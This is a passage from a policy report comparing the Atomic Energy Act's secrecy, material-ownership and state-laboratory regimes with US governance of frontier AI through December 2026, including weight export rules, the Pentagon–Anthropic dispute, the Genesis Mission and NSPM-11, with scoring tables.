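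The control would at first apply to models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to the bureau's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It exempted published weights and the weights of any unpublished model less powerful than the best published one, even above the threshold. The National Law Review explained that developers could compare a model with published ones themselves, using guidance from the bureau and technical opinions from government experts, or ask the bureau to decide whether it qualified. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could send even controlled weights to most of the world without applying for a licence.

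The exemption for published weights makes this rule almost the opposite of the born-secret rule. A company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model more powerful than any published one needed a licence or an exception to send the private weights abroad. The 1946 Act made publishing an offence, but this rule stopped applying if the company put the weights on a public website, where any foreign government could download them. The rule also weakened as published models improved, because each better one exempted more private models.

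The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe. The bureau said it would not enforce the rule while it completed the withdrawal, so the first American export control on model weights never restrained anyone.

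### Whether atomic law already covers some models

Congress may have unintentionally made a few models secret. Zhang and Henderson point out that the definition of Restricted Data, which the 1954 Act kept with small changes, doesn't depend on who or what produces the data. If a model writes out a workable design for a nuclear weapon, its output may well be Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the design entirely from public sources. The government made the same argument about Morland's article in its case against *The Progressive*.

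They then distinguish models by how the public can access them. A company that keeps its weights private can block dangerous answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Filtering is extremely difficult once the weights are published. If users can extract the design, then the weights, or the part of them that holds the information, may have been Restricted Data from the moment training put it there. On this reading, the law may already forbid companies from releasing certain models.

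The Act still requires intent to cause the harm or reason to believe it will result. Zhang and Henderson think the opinion in *The Progressive* makes this easy to show, because Warren seemed to infer the editors' reason to believe from the danger of the material. They add that companies' own public warnings about nuclear risks could count against them. This seems to be a correct reading of Warren, but one trial judge's opinion, which binds no other court, is weak support for the argument. Nobody has tested the argument on a model. Zhang and Henderson also wonder whether restricting information is the right tool once an ordinary person can use a model that reconstructs such secrets.

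Export law raises the same problem for other weapons. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that the Law Reform Institute put plain questions, without tricks, to public models from four leading American developers. Each model produced information in at least one category of weapons technology that would probably need an export licence. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. Export rules exempt published information, but a private answer to one user is not a publication, and a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published. The article concludes that companies running such models may already be exporters legally, and criticises the two responsible agencies for not telling them what to do about it.

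All these laws protect knowledge about weapons. If the most capable model in the world contained no information about nuclear physics, the Atomic Energy Act would still let its developer publish every detail of how it works.

### The First Amendment

A law like the draft clause would be challenged in court immediately. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid publication in advance, and presume that they are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher argue that a scheme for classifying AI research would become a prior restraint as soon as the government enforced it. To overcome the presumption, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case.

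The student's method would probably fail that test. It would cause harm only if somebody used it to train a dangerous model and somebody then misused the model or lost control of it. A defender of the clause would reply that Morland's article was also several steps away from any explosion, but Warren found the danger direct and immediate because the article would speed up other countries' work. That reply is fair, but Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb does. Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI, and thought a restraint on AI research would survive only if hard evidence supported it. If such evidence appeared, the legal answer could change.

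Another reply is that much of AI is not speech. Mark and Scher rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as an academic project and challenged the rule that required a licence to publish it. The courts in that case, in the 1990s, treated readable source code as a way for people to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher think the same protection would probably cover training algorithms, which people write, discuss and teach, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine and mean nothing to a human reader. They admit that the precedent is not binding and that the question is open.

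If they are right, the Constitution gives the least protection to model weights, which the 2025 rule tried to control, and the most to ideas, which the born-secret rule would reach. A government could plausibly forbid a company to publish weights, but it would be much harder to forbid the student to explain an idea.

Supporters of controls can also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups in the case were about to attack. Mark and Scher use it to defend a system in which companies need approval before they release a model. Courts accept licensing of speech more readily when the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, judges can review them, and the government must justify a refusal. *Holder* gives less support to the draft clause, which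 sets no deadline for a decision and keeps an idea secret until an official acts.

Congress would have to pass the law itself. Mark and Scher find no existing power to classify private AI research, and they expect courts to strike down an agency's claim to that power, because judges now want clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question this important. A statute would also help on the constitutional question, since Warren called the existence of a specific statute the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case. But no higher court has ever confirmed even the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule, although the case for secrecy is about as strong for nuclear weapons as for anything.

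### The scores for information

| Subject and date | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | 4 | 4 |
| Atomic energy, 1955 | 4 | 4 |
| Atomic energy, 1970 | 4 | 3 |
| Frontier AI, end of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier AI, end of 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier AI, peak in May 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | 0 | 0 |

Congress kept the born-secret rule in 1954, so atomic energy scores 4 in law throughout. By 1970 the Commission had released so much about reactors that companies in civilian power largely decided for themselves what to publish, but the centrifuge companies could not. That justifies a 3 in practice, though someone who gives more weight to the centrifuges could defend a 4.

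The weights control scores 2 on paper because it was binding but covered only exports of certain unpublished files. It scores 0 in practice because the bureau never enforced it.

The zeros for the end of 2024 and December 2026 are debatable. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would protect unreleased weights from thieves and insiders, which might justify a 1 for 2024. The score is 0 because the companies remained free to publish those weights. The government's classified benchmark for testing models does not raise the December 2026 score, because the benchmark is the government's own information.

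Zhang and Henderson's argument could have a larger effect. If a court agreed that the Atomic Energy Act covers models that can output nuclear weapon designs, frontier AI would score 2 in law from the date of the first such model. The Act is binding and permanent, but it would restrict only the information in a model about nuclear weapons and nuclear material. The score in practice would remain 0 until somebody enforced the Act.

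## Government ownership of fissile material and the plants that make it

Sections 4 and 5 of the 1946 Act covered fissile material and the plants that made it, while the secrecy rules in sections 10 and 11 covered knowledge.

### Title, plants and ore

Because the Commission owned all fissile material "now or hereafter produced", the U.S. Congress promised just compensation to anyone who already had some or later made it lawfully in private research. The Commission could let that person keep the material in a laboratory, but not own it. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became illegal to possess or transfer fissile material without the Commission's authorization. It was also illegal to export or import it, or to take even an indirect part in producing it abroad. Compensation cost the Treasury very little, because the government had made almost all of the material.

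Except for research, nobody could build, sell or buy production equipment without a licence from the Commission. The contractors that ran the Commission's plants had to submit reports, accept frequent inspections and get permission before subcontracting any work. The President decided at least once a year how much fissile material the plants would produce.

Uranium ore stayed in private hands and was controlled only after it left the ground, when every transfer needed a licence unless the quantity was unimportant. The Commission could not demand reports on ore still in the ground, or reports that would discourage independent prospecting. It could guarantee prices to attract miners, and it could requisition ore in return for payment. Control tightened as the uranium got closer to being usable in a bomb, from licences for the ore to state ownership of the fissile material.

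The government owned the fissile material it lent to scientists and organizations, so it had to keep track of where it was, according to *Material Control and Accounting*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work. Officials recorded deposits and withdrawals much as a bank does. They could not count plutonium, so they weighed it and tested its purity.

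The government's plutonium accounts were never exact. The Department of Energy reports that the government produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and September 1994 and had 99.5 tonnes left. Bomb tests and waste explain much of the difference, but 2.8 tonnes were "inventory differences", or gaps between the recorded and measured amounts. That is enough for more than 450 bombs at six kilograms each, roughly the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. Measurement errors and plutonium stuck in pipes can produce such gaps, so the figure is not evidence of theft. Accounting can still reveal some thefts, because taking plutonium from a vault reduces the amount left there.

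### How long the monopoly lasted

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors under licence, but not the fuel. It declared that the government owned all such material essential to the common defence and security. A power company borrowed its uranium from the Atomic Energy Commission, usually for a charge. Any plutonium the reactor made from that uranium belonged to the United States, which paid the company a "fair price" for producing it. In February 1956 President Eisenhower approved 40,000 kilograms of material for reactors at home and abroad, and the Commission reported that it had issued three construction permits for power reactors in the same period.

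Congress ended mandatory government title in August 1964 by passing *Public Law 88-489* (1964), the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. The act deleted the finding that government title was essential and extinguished every title the government held solely because the law had required it. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), President Lyndon Johnson said the requirement was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry.

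Private owners still needed a licence, and the Commission could still requisition their material if it paid them. Congress phased in the change, letting power companies continue to lease fuel from the Commission until the middle of 1973. From 1969 the Commission could enrich privately owned uranium for a fee. The government had given up exclusive ownership of the fuel after eighteen years, but it kept the enrichment plants, which were much harder for anyone else to build.

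### Looking for AI's fissile material

Advanced chips, model weights and trained researchers are the three candidates for AI's equivalent of fissile material. Fissile material suited state ownership because it was scarce, nobody could copy it, every bomb needed it, and inspectors could detect both the material and the plants that made it. None of the three candidates has all of these properties.

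| Candidate | Scarcity | Detectability | Copying | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Only very large plants make it | Gives off radiation, and the plants are conspicuous | Impossible | Every bomb |
| Advanced chips | Few factories make them | Large clusters are conspicuous, single chips are not | Very difficult | Many for training, few for running a model |
| Model weights | Expensive to produce | Almost none | Minutes | Running that model |
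| Trained researchers | Years of training | Employers know them, but ideas are invisible | Slow for skills, quick for ideas | Designing new models |

Chips come closest to fissile material in scarcity. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and a developer gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations in ninety days then takes about 32,000 chips, which would cost nearly $1 billion at $30,000 each. A handful of factories, most importantly in Taiwan, make almost all of these chips. A building that runs 32,000 of them is hard to hide because it needs tens of megawatts of electricity, but smugglers have taken advantage of how easily a single chip can be hidden.

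The number of chips that a developer needs can also fall. The graduate student's imaginary training method, which halves the computing required, would cut the number from 32,000 to 16,000. Physics dictates a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for chips. Any law based on a quantity of chips would therefore need regular revision.

Unlike fissile material, model weights can be copied, and it can take only minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves that in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. If the company limited all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same copy would take more than eleven days. The limit would give security staff a chance to notice the copying, but it would not prevent it.

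Six kilograms of plutonium would make a ball about nine centimetres across. A thief would have to carry it past guards and radiation detectors, and the next inventory might reveal the loss. Someone who steals weights only copies the file, so an inventory would find nothing missing. The thief also doesn't need 32,000 chips, because a single server with eight chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold the whole terabyte.

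Researchers are scarce and necessary, but a government cannot own them. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and researchers who resign take their knowledge with them. Congress dealt with this problem in 1946 by requiring background investigations before people could see secrets.

The closest analogy treats data centres full of chips as the plants of section 4 and weights as the material of section 5. It works fairly well for the plants but not for the material. Owning plutonium was worthwhile because a government that held all of it knew that nobody else had any, and owning weights gives no such assurance.

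### What a title law would have required

A chip law modelled on the 1946 Act would define the chips by their speed and declare that all of them in the United States belonged to an AI Commission. The Fifth Amendment would require the government to compensate the owners. A large developer may use a million chips, which at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, before any payment for the buildings. The Commission would then have to run the data centres, probably through contractors, or lease the chips back.

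The ban on taking even an indirect part in production abroad would be the hardest rule to carry over to AI. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is based in California and has most of its chips made in Taiwan. A literal copy of the ban would outlaw its main business. Congress would have to exempt Taiwan or wait years for enough factories to be built in the United States.

A weights law could be shorter, giving the Commission all rights in the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would also have to cover copies and any new model made by adjusting the original. The 1946 definition similarly covered material "artificially enriched" with plutonium or uranium-235. Companies could keep running their models under licence and sell the answers, much as power companies in the late 1950s sold electricity made with the government's fuel.

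Setting the price the government would pay for a model would be difficult. In 1954 Congress required the Commission to consider what the material was worth for the government's intended use, and allowed it to consider the cost of production. If the payment covered only the cost of training, investors would have no reason to fund the next model, and the Commission would soon have to pay for training. Courts might well require payment of the market value instead, which for a leading model could be a large part of the company's value.

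The weights law would not affect copies already abroad. A law giving the government title to chips would cost far more, but the government could withhold the chips it owned.

### The 2023 order's reporting duty

The United States passed no such law, but for about a year it required reports. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Department of Commerce to obtain information from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to describe the work and its security measures, state who owned and possessed the model's weights, and hand over the results of its safety tests.

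The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

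The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the President collect information about industry and make companies prioritise defence orders. Critics objected that Congress had written the law to secure supplies, not to supervise a technology. The order's defenders could reply that it only required information, which the law plainly lets a President collect, but no court settled the matter.

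The reporting duty was due to start within ninety days, by the end of January 2024. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not completed it when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds similarities between some tasks in the 2023 order and those in Trump's June 2026 order, which asks companies to take part in a voluntary review.

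The closest provision in the 1946 Act let the Commission require reports on who held uranium ore and where they shipped it. The Commission could also requisition the ore and refuse a licence to move it. The Department of Commerce would have learned where the large clusters were, but the order gave it no power to take them or shut them down.

### Government shares in chip companies

The Trump administration went further towards ownership. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy almost 10 percent of Intel, an American chip maker, for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants Intel had already won under the 2022 law subsidising chip factories, and the rest from a secure-chip programme for defence. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

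The government's one-tenth stake in Intel is public property, but it is a poor counterpart to Oak Ridge. The stake does not give the government ownership of Intel's chips or the power to decide who may buy them, and Intel did not make the chips that most frontier models depended on.

The revenue shares are even further from the 1946 model. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, with 25 percent going to the government. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government never held title to the chips, and it earned more when more of them were exported, whereas the 1946 Act prohibited the export of fissile material.

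### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that doesn't own something can order the owner to supply it, or can refuse to buy it. In February 2026 the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, threatened either to order Anthropic to supply its Claude models or to refuse to buy them.

The department had been using Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February, the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company to accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District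 of California says this account of the meeting is undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. It never used the Defense Production Act, so it is still unclear whether the Act could force a company to supply a product on terms it has never offered.

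The department's case rested on its dependence on Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael feared that the company might make its software stop working. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, makes a more moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital product creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

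Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Its restrictions were only contract terms, and it could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. It also suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding.

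The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws, together with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She saw the threats as contradictory, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. She also accepted that the department could choose its own supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

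The contradiction is perhaps weaker than Lin suggests, because a department that badly needs a product has reason to fear a supplier who might withhold it. But that fear is a better reason to find another supplier than to forbid contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a broader law from 2018, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the ruling depended heavily on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive, so the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped the behaviour of each new version through training, and the department could not keep using old versions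 indefinitely. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority took seriously the possibility that a model could shut down during an operation. The majority found no retaliation because it believed the department had acted on the refused contract term and not on the company's opinions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deliberate deception, not restrictions a supplier openly writes into its contract. According to Bot Mutiny, she also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that had supported Anthropic in court, also objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling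 leaves contractors uncertain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Henderson's warning is about the point where refusing to buy begins to resemble command. When an ordinary customer walks away, a supplier loses one contract. Anthropic says that the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk has cost it billions of dollars by making other customers wary. Hegseth's order to contractors would have extended the boycott much further. After the first, provisional rulings in the spring, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported a narrower restriction, under which contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere.

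None of this gave the government any rights in Claude's weights. Under the 1946 Act, the President could direct the Commission to deliver fissile material or weapons to the armed forces without negotiating terms with a private supplier. Even when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to one model in June 2026, the weights remained the company's property.

### The scores for material

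| Subject and date | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | 4 | 4 |
| Atomic energy, 1955 | 4 | 4 |
| Atomic energy, 1970 | 3 | 3 |
| Frontier AI, end of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier AI, end of 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | 1 | 0 |

Atomic energy still scores 4 in 1955 because the government owned all fissile material, although private companies could by then own licensed reactors. By 1970 it scores 3 because companies could also own the fuel, under strict licences. The score depends on who could own the material, so the government's hold on enrichment does not raise it to 4.

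Frontier AI scores 1 in law because the government acquired a small stake in Intel, a chip maker, through a voluntary transaction. It scores 0 in practice because the stake had no visible effect on who controlled the chips or weights behind frontier models. The supply-chain designation and the revenue shares add nothing to the score because neither transferred ownership. The threat to use the Defense Production Act doesn't count because the scale covers only actions. Publicly owned computers count toward the score on laboratories instead, since government ownership of some machines does not stop companies from owning the rest.

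The score for the end of 2024 depends most on which category the 2023 order's reporting duty belongs in. This report counts it under permission, like the hypothetical reporting law used to explain the scale. Someone who saw the duty as the start of a national inventory of chips and weights could count it under material instead, which would give frontier AI a 2 in law for that date.

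## State laboratories

The Atomic Energy Commission owned its laboratories but contracted universities and companies to run them, an arrangement known as government-owned, contractor-operated. The Commission paid for the land, buildings and equipment, set the goals and budget, and reimbursed the contractors' costs. The contractors hired the staff and managed the work. The University of Chicago ran Argonne, and the chemical company Union Carbide took over the laboratory at Oak Ridge in 1948. The arrangement was attractive partly because contractors could hire scientists without civil-service pay scales.

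### Los Alamos under contract

The Army acquired the site at Los Alamos in the winter of 1942–43 by buying out a boys' boarding school and taking over national forest land around it. The Commission inherited all of it, including the houses the scientists rented. Guards controlled entry to the town until 1957.

The staff at Los Alamos worked for the University of California, which had held the contract since 1943. At first the Army did not tell the university officer who negotiated the contract what the laboratory was for. After the war the university still employed the director, Norris Bradbury, and several thousand others, but it had little say over what they worked on.

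The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb shows that the government set the direction of weapons work. In autumn 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme, and most of the commissioners agreed. On 31 January 1950 President Truman told the Commission to go ahead, and Los Alamos moved to a six-day week. The scientists still had influence, since nobody in Washington could invent a workable design. But when Edward Teller complained that Los Alamos was too slow, the Commission made the decision to open a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in 1952.

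A physicist at Los Alamos who wanted to publish a measurement needed clearance before sending the paper to a journal. A senior scientist first compared the paper with the Commission's declassification guide, which listed the topics that could be released. If the paper fitted the guide, the Commission's declassification office cleared it. Questions that the guide did not settle went to Washington. The government also took the rights to inventions that the staff made on the job.

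### The size of the system

In fiscal year 1950 the Commission spent a little over $500 million, more than 1 percent of all federal spending. The Commission and its contractors employed about 55,000 people, close to the number at the handover. Its plants used roughly 1 percent of the country's electricity.

These figures grew quickly after the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949 and the start of the Korean War. The Commission built enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio and a plutonium works in South Carolina. By 1953 it was spending about $1.8 billion a year, and well over 100,000 people worked for it or its contractors. By the middle of the decade it used close to a tenth of the nation's electricity. Most of this went into production, and the laboratories were a fairly small part of the total.

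### A Los Alamos for AI

The same arrangement would have put the leading AI models on government-owned computers. Suppose an AI Commission owns a data centre with 100,000 chips in Tennessee and hires a company to run it. The researchers work for the company, but each needs a security clearance. Every autumn the company proposes next year's training runs, and the Commission approves some, drops others and adds one that the Pentagon wants. The government owns the finished weights. If researchers find a better training method, a reviewer decides whether they may share it outside the laboratory.

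The company could profit from this arrangement, but it would be selling management services and could not release the model, set its price or restrict its use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms could not have arisen at Los Alamos, because the University of California had no rights to the bombs its staff designed.

Setting up such a system would be harder now than in 1946. The Army had built the atomic laboratories itself, so Congress only had to transfer them from one agency to another. An AI Commission would have to buy existing companies, or build its own laboratories and hope to overtake those companies.

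The indicator for this control is the state's share of frontier training. It is the percentage of the computing used to train frontier models in a given year that went to runs for which the government both supplied the machines and set the goal. A run in which a company rents time on a public supercomputer to train its own product would not count. For the score in practice, no such training earns a 0, less than 10% a 1, from 10% to 50% a 2, more than 50% a 3, and nearly all a 4.

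### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work. Gibbons quotes this call.

Despite its name, the commission's proposal had little in common with Los Alamos. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign large multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before any others. It did not ask for state laboratories, so the companies would have kept their machines and staff, with the government as a very large customer.

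Congress did not create the programme. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners went to the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres. The nearest thing to a public programme came ten months later.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to set up the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The department was an obvious choice. It runs 17 national laboratories and traces its origins to the Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission, as the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) notes.

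The goal, though, is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes training "scientific foundation models" on the laboratories' data and building AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. A scientific one might predict how an alloy behaves under radiation, and it could be very valuable without being a frontier model in the sense used here.

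The early money went mostly to the laboratories. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reports that the department announced $320 million for scientific AI projects in December 2025. By the following summer, companies had a much larger role. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments, a first group of 278 projects, and a consortium of over 340 members, 157 of them private companies. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, found that more companies took part in those projects than universities, national laboratories or any other kind of organisation.

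Companies are also contributing to the programme. In October 2026 eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. These figures may be overstated, because companies choose the price at which they count credits for their own products. Even so, the arrangement differs from that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which paid its contractors and did not require any of them to supply a billion dollars' worth of their own equipment.

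Congress has been less generous than the announcements suggest. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for the office that runs Genesis, to pay for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. According to the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026), the money would come from unspent infrastructure funds. The same request includes $27.4 billion for nuclear weapons work. The House's spending bill gave the new office nothing and gave the older Office of Science $1.39 billion more than requested. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the effort would last only if Congress wrote it into law and spent more on research.

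Companies also have a large part in the machines. Lux, the first Genesis supercomputer, opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) describes it as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department. At the deal's announcement, an official said that the department would house the machines, the companies would supply and pay for them, and both sides would share the computing power. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the government supplied everything except the people, who came from the contractor.

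At Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle are building Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. Solstice will be the largest AI machine at any Department of Energy laboratory, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*.

### The public share of AI computing

The Department of Energy had the world's three fastest supercomputers on the November 2025 TOP500 list: El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. But the list ranks machines by their speed at the high-precision arithmetic that physicists need for simulations, and AI companies rarely enter theirs, so it doesn't show whether the government leads in computing for AI.

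Electric power gives a rough but fairer comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* puts Solstice at 200 megawatts. Equinox has a tenth as many chips, so it might need 20 megawatts. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together use about 95 megawatts. The total for these large public machines is a little over 300 megawatts.

OpenAI reported having about 1,900 megawatts of computing at the end of 2025. Anthropic's 2025 contract with Google was to bring it well over 1,000 more megawatts during 2026. If these two private companies have a total of 2,900 megawatts, the public share is 315 out of 3,215, or just under 10 percent.

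This figure is almost certainly too high, because it counts Solstice as finished and leaves out all the computing that Google, Meta and SpaceX use themselves. Companies use much of their capacity to serve customers rather than train models, which makes the figure too low, but this is unlikely to offset the other errors. Spending also supports a lower figure. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest over $600 billion in 2026, mostly for AI, more than a hundred times the federal commitments to Genesis.

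The government could do all of this with its machines, but as far as anyone outside can tell, its share of frontier training is zero. Companies trained all the leading models on machines they own or rent. A secret state project is conceivable, but it would need tens of thousands of chips, a conspicuous power supply and many of the few hundred people who know how to train frontier models, whose employers would notice them leaving.

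A lack of chips is only part of the explanation. With chips like those in the earlier 32,000-chip example, Solstice could complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Its Blackwell chips are faster, so the real time would be shorter. The department could train a fairly large general-purpose model if it had the staff, the methods and instructions to do so. Matching the nuclear programme's scale would take a tenth of American electricity. That is nearly 50 gigawatts today, enough for about 240 machines the size of Solstice.

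### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI delivered the weights later that year, and scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, could then use the model on a classified network.

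Eighty years earlier, Army convoys had brought plutonium to Los Alamos from Hanford, a government-owned plant. The weights came from a private company, OpenAI, which kept the original. The laboratory is more independent than an ordinary customer because its copy runs on a machine that is not connected to OpenAI, so the company cannot switch it off. But the copy will be out of date within months, and the laboratory has to get the next one from a company.

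### NSPM-11, provision by provision

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a directive on AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and others with national security work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024. Its main provisions are these:

| Provision | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 2(a), 4(a) | Get the most advanced models into use quickly, from several vendors |
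| 2(b) | Adapt commercial or open-source AI, and customise or develop their own where commercial products will not do |
| 2(c) | Ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval |
| 2(d) | Avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, with commanders and agency heads accountable |
| 3(a) | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |
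| 3(b) | End contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with waivers of up to a year |
| 3(c)–(e) | Write governance rules and a classified annex, and review policies every year |
| 4(b) | Plan high-security AI computing centres and a test range, if Congress provides the money |
| 4(c) | Help willing companies to protect their models, including from copying by rivals |
| 4(d) | Use Genesis to develop national security applications |
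| 4(e), 4(f) | Study foreign AI, and exchange data and models between agencies |
| 5(a)–(c) | Hire and train staff, and start a reserve of outside experts |
| 5(d)–(f) | Research reliable and controllable AI, and set common security practices and testing methods |

The most important provision here, 2(b), makes commercial technology the default and reserves in-house development for cases in which security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The Atomic Energy Commission made in-house development the default.

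Provision 2(c) would use a contract to secure the control that the Commission had through ownership. A contractor could not switch off a bomb in the government's vault, so no clause was needed to prevent it. The memorandum's only penalty, under 3(b), is the loss of government business. That could hurt a company, but it would also leave the agency without the product, which is presumably why the memorandum allows waivers and calls for several vendors.

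The high-security centres in 4(b) are the closest thing to a new Los Alamos. If the government built them and trained frontier models there, the score for laboratories would have to rise. The memorandum called only for a roadmap within ninety days, by 3 September, and the centres' stated purpose is to give agencies enough computing for "next-generation AI systems". Agencies could use that computing to train models, but they could just as well use it to run models they had bought.

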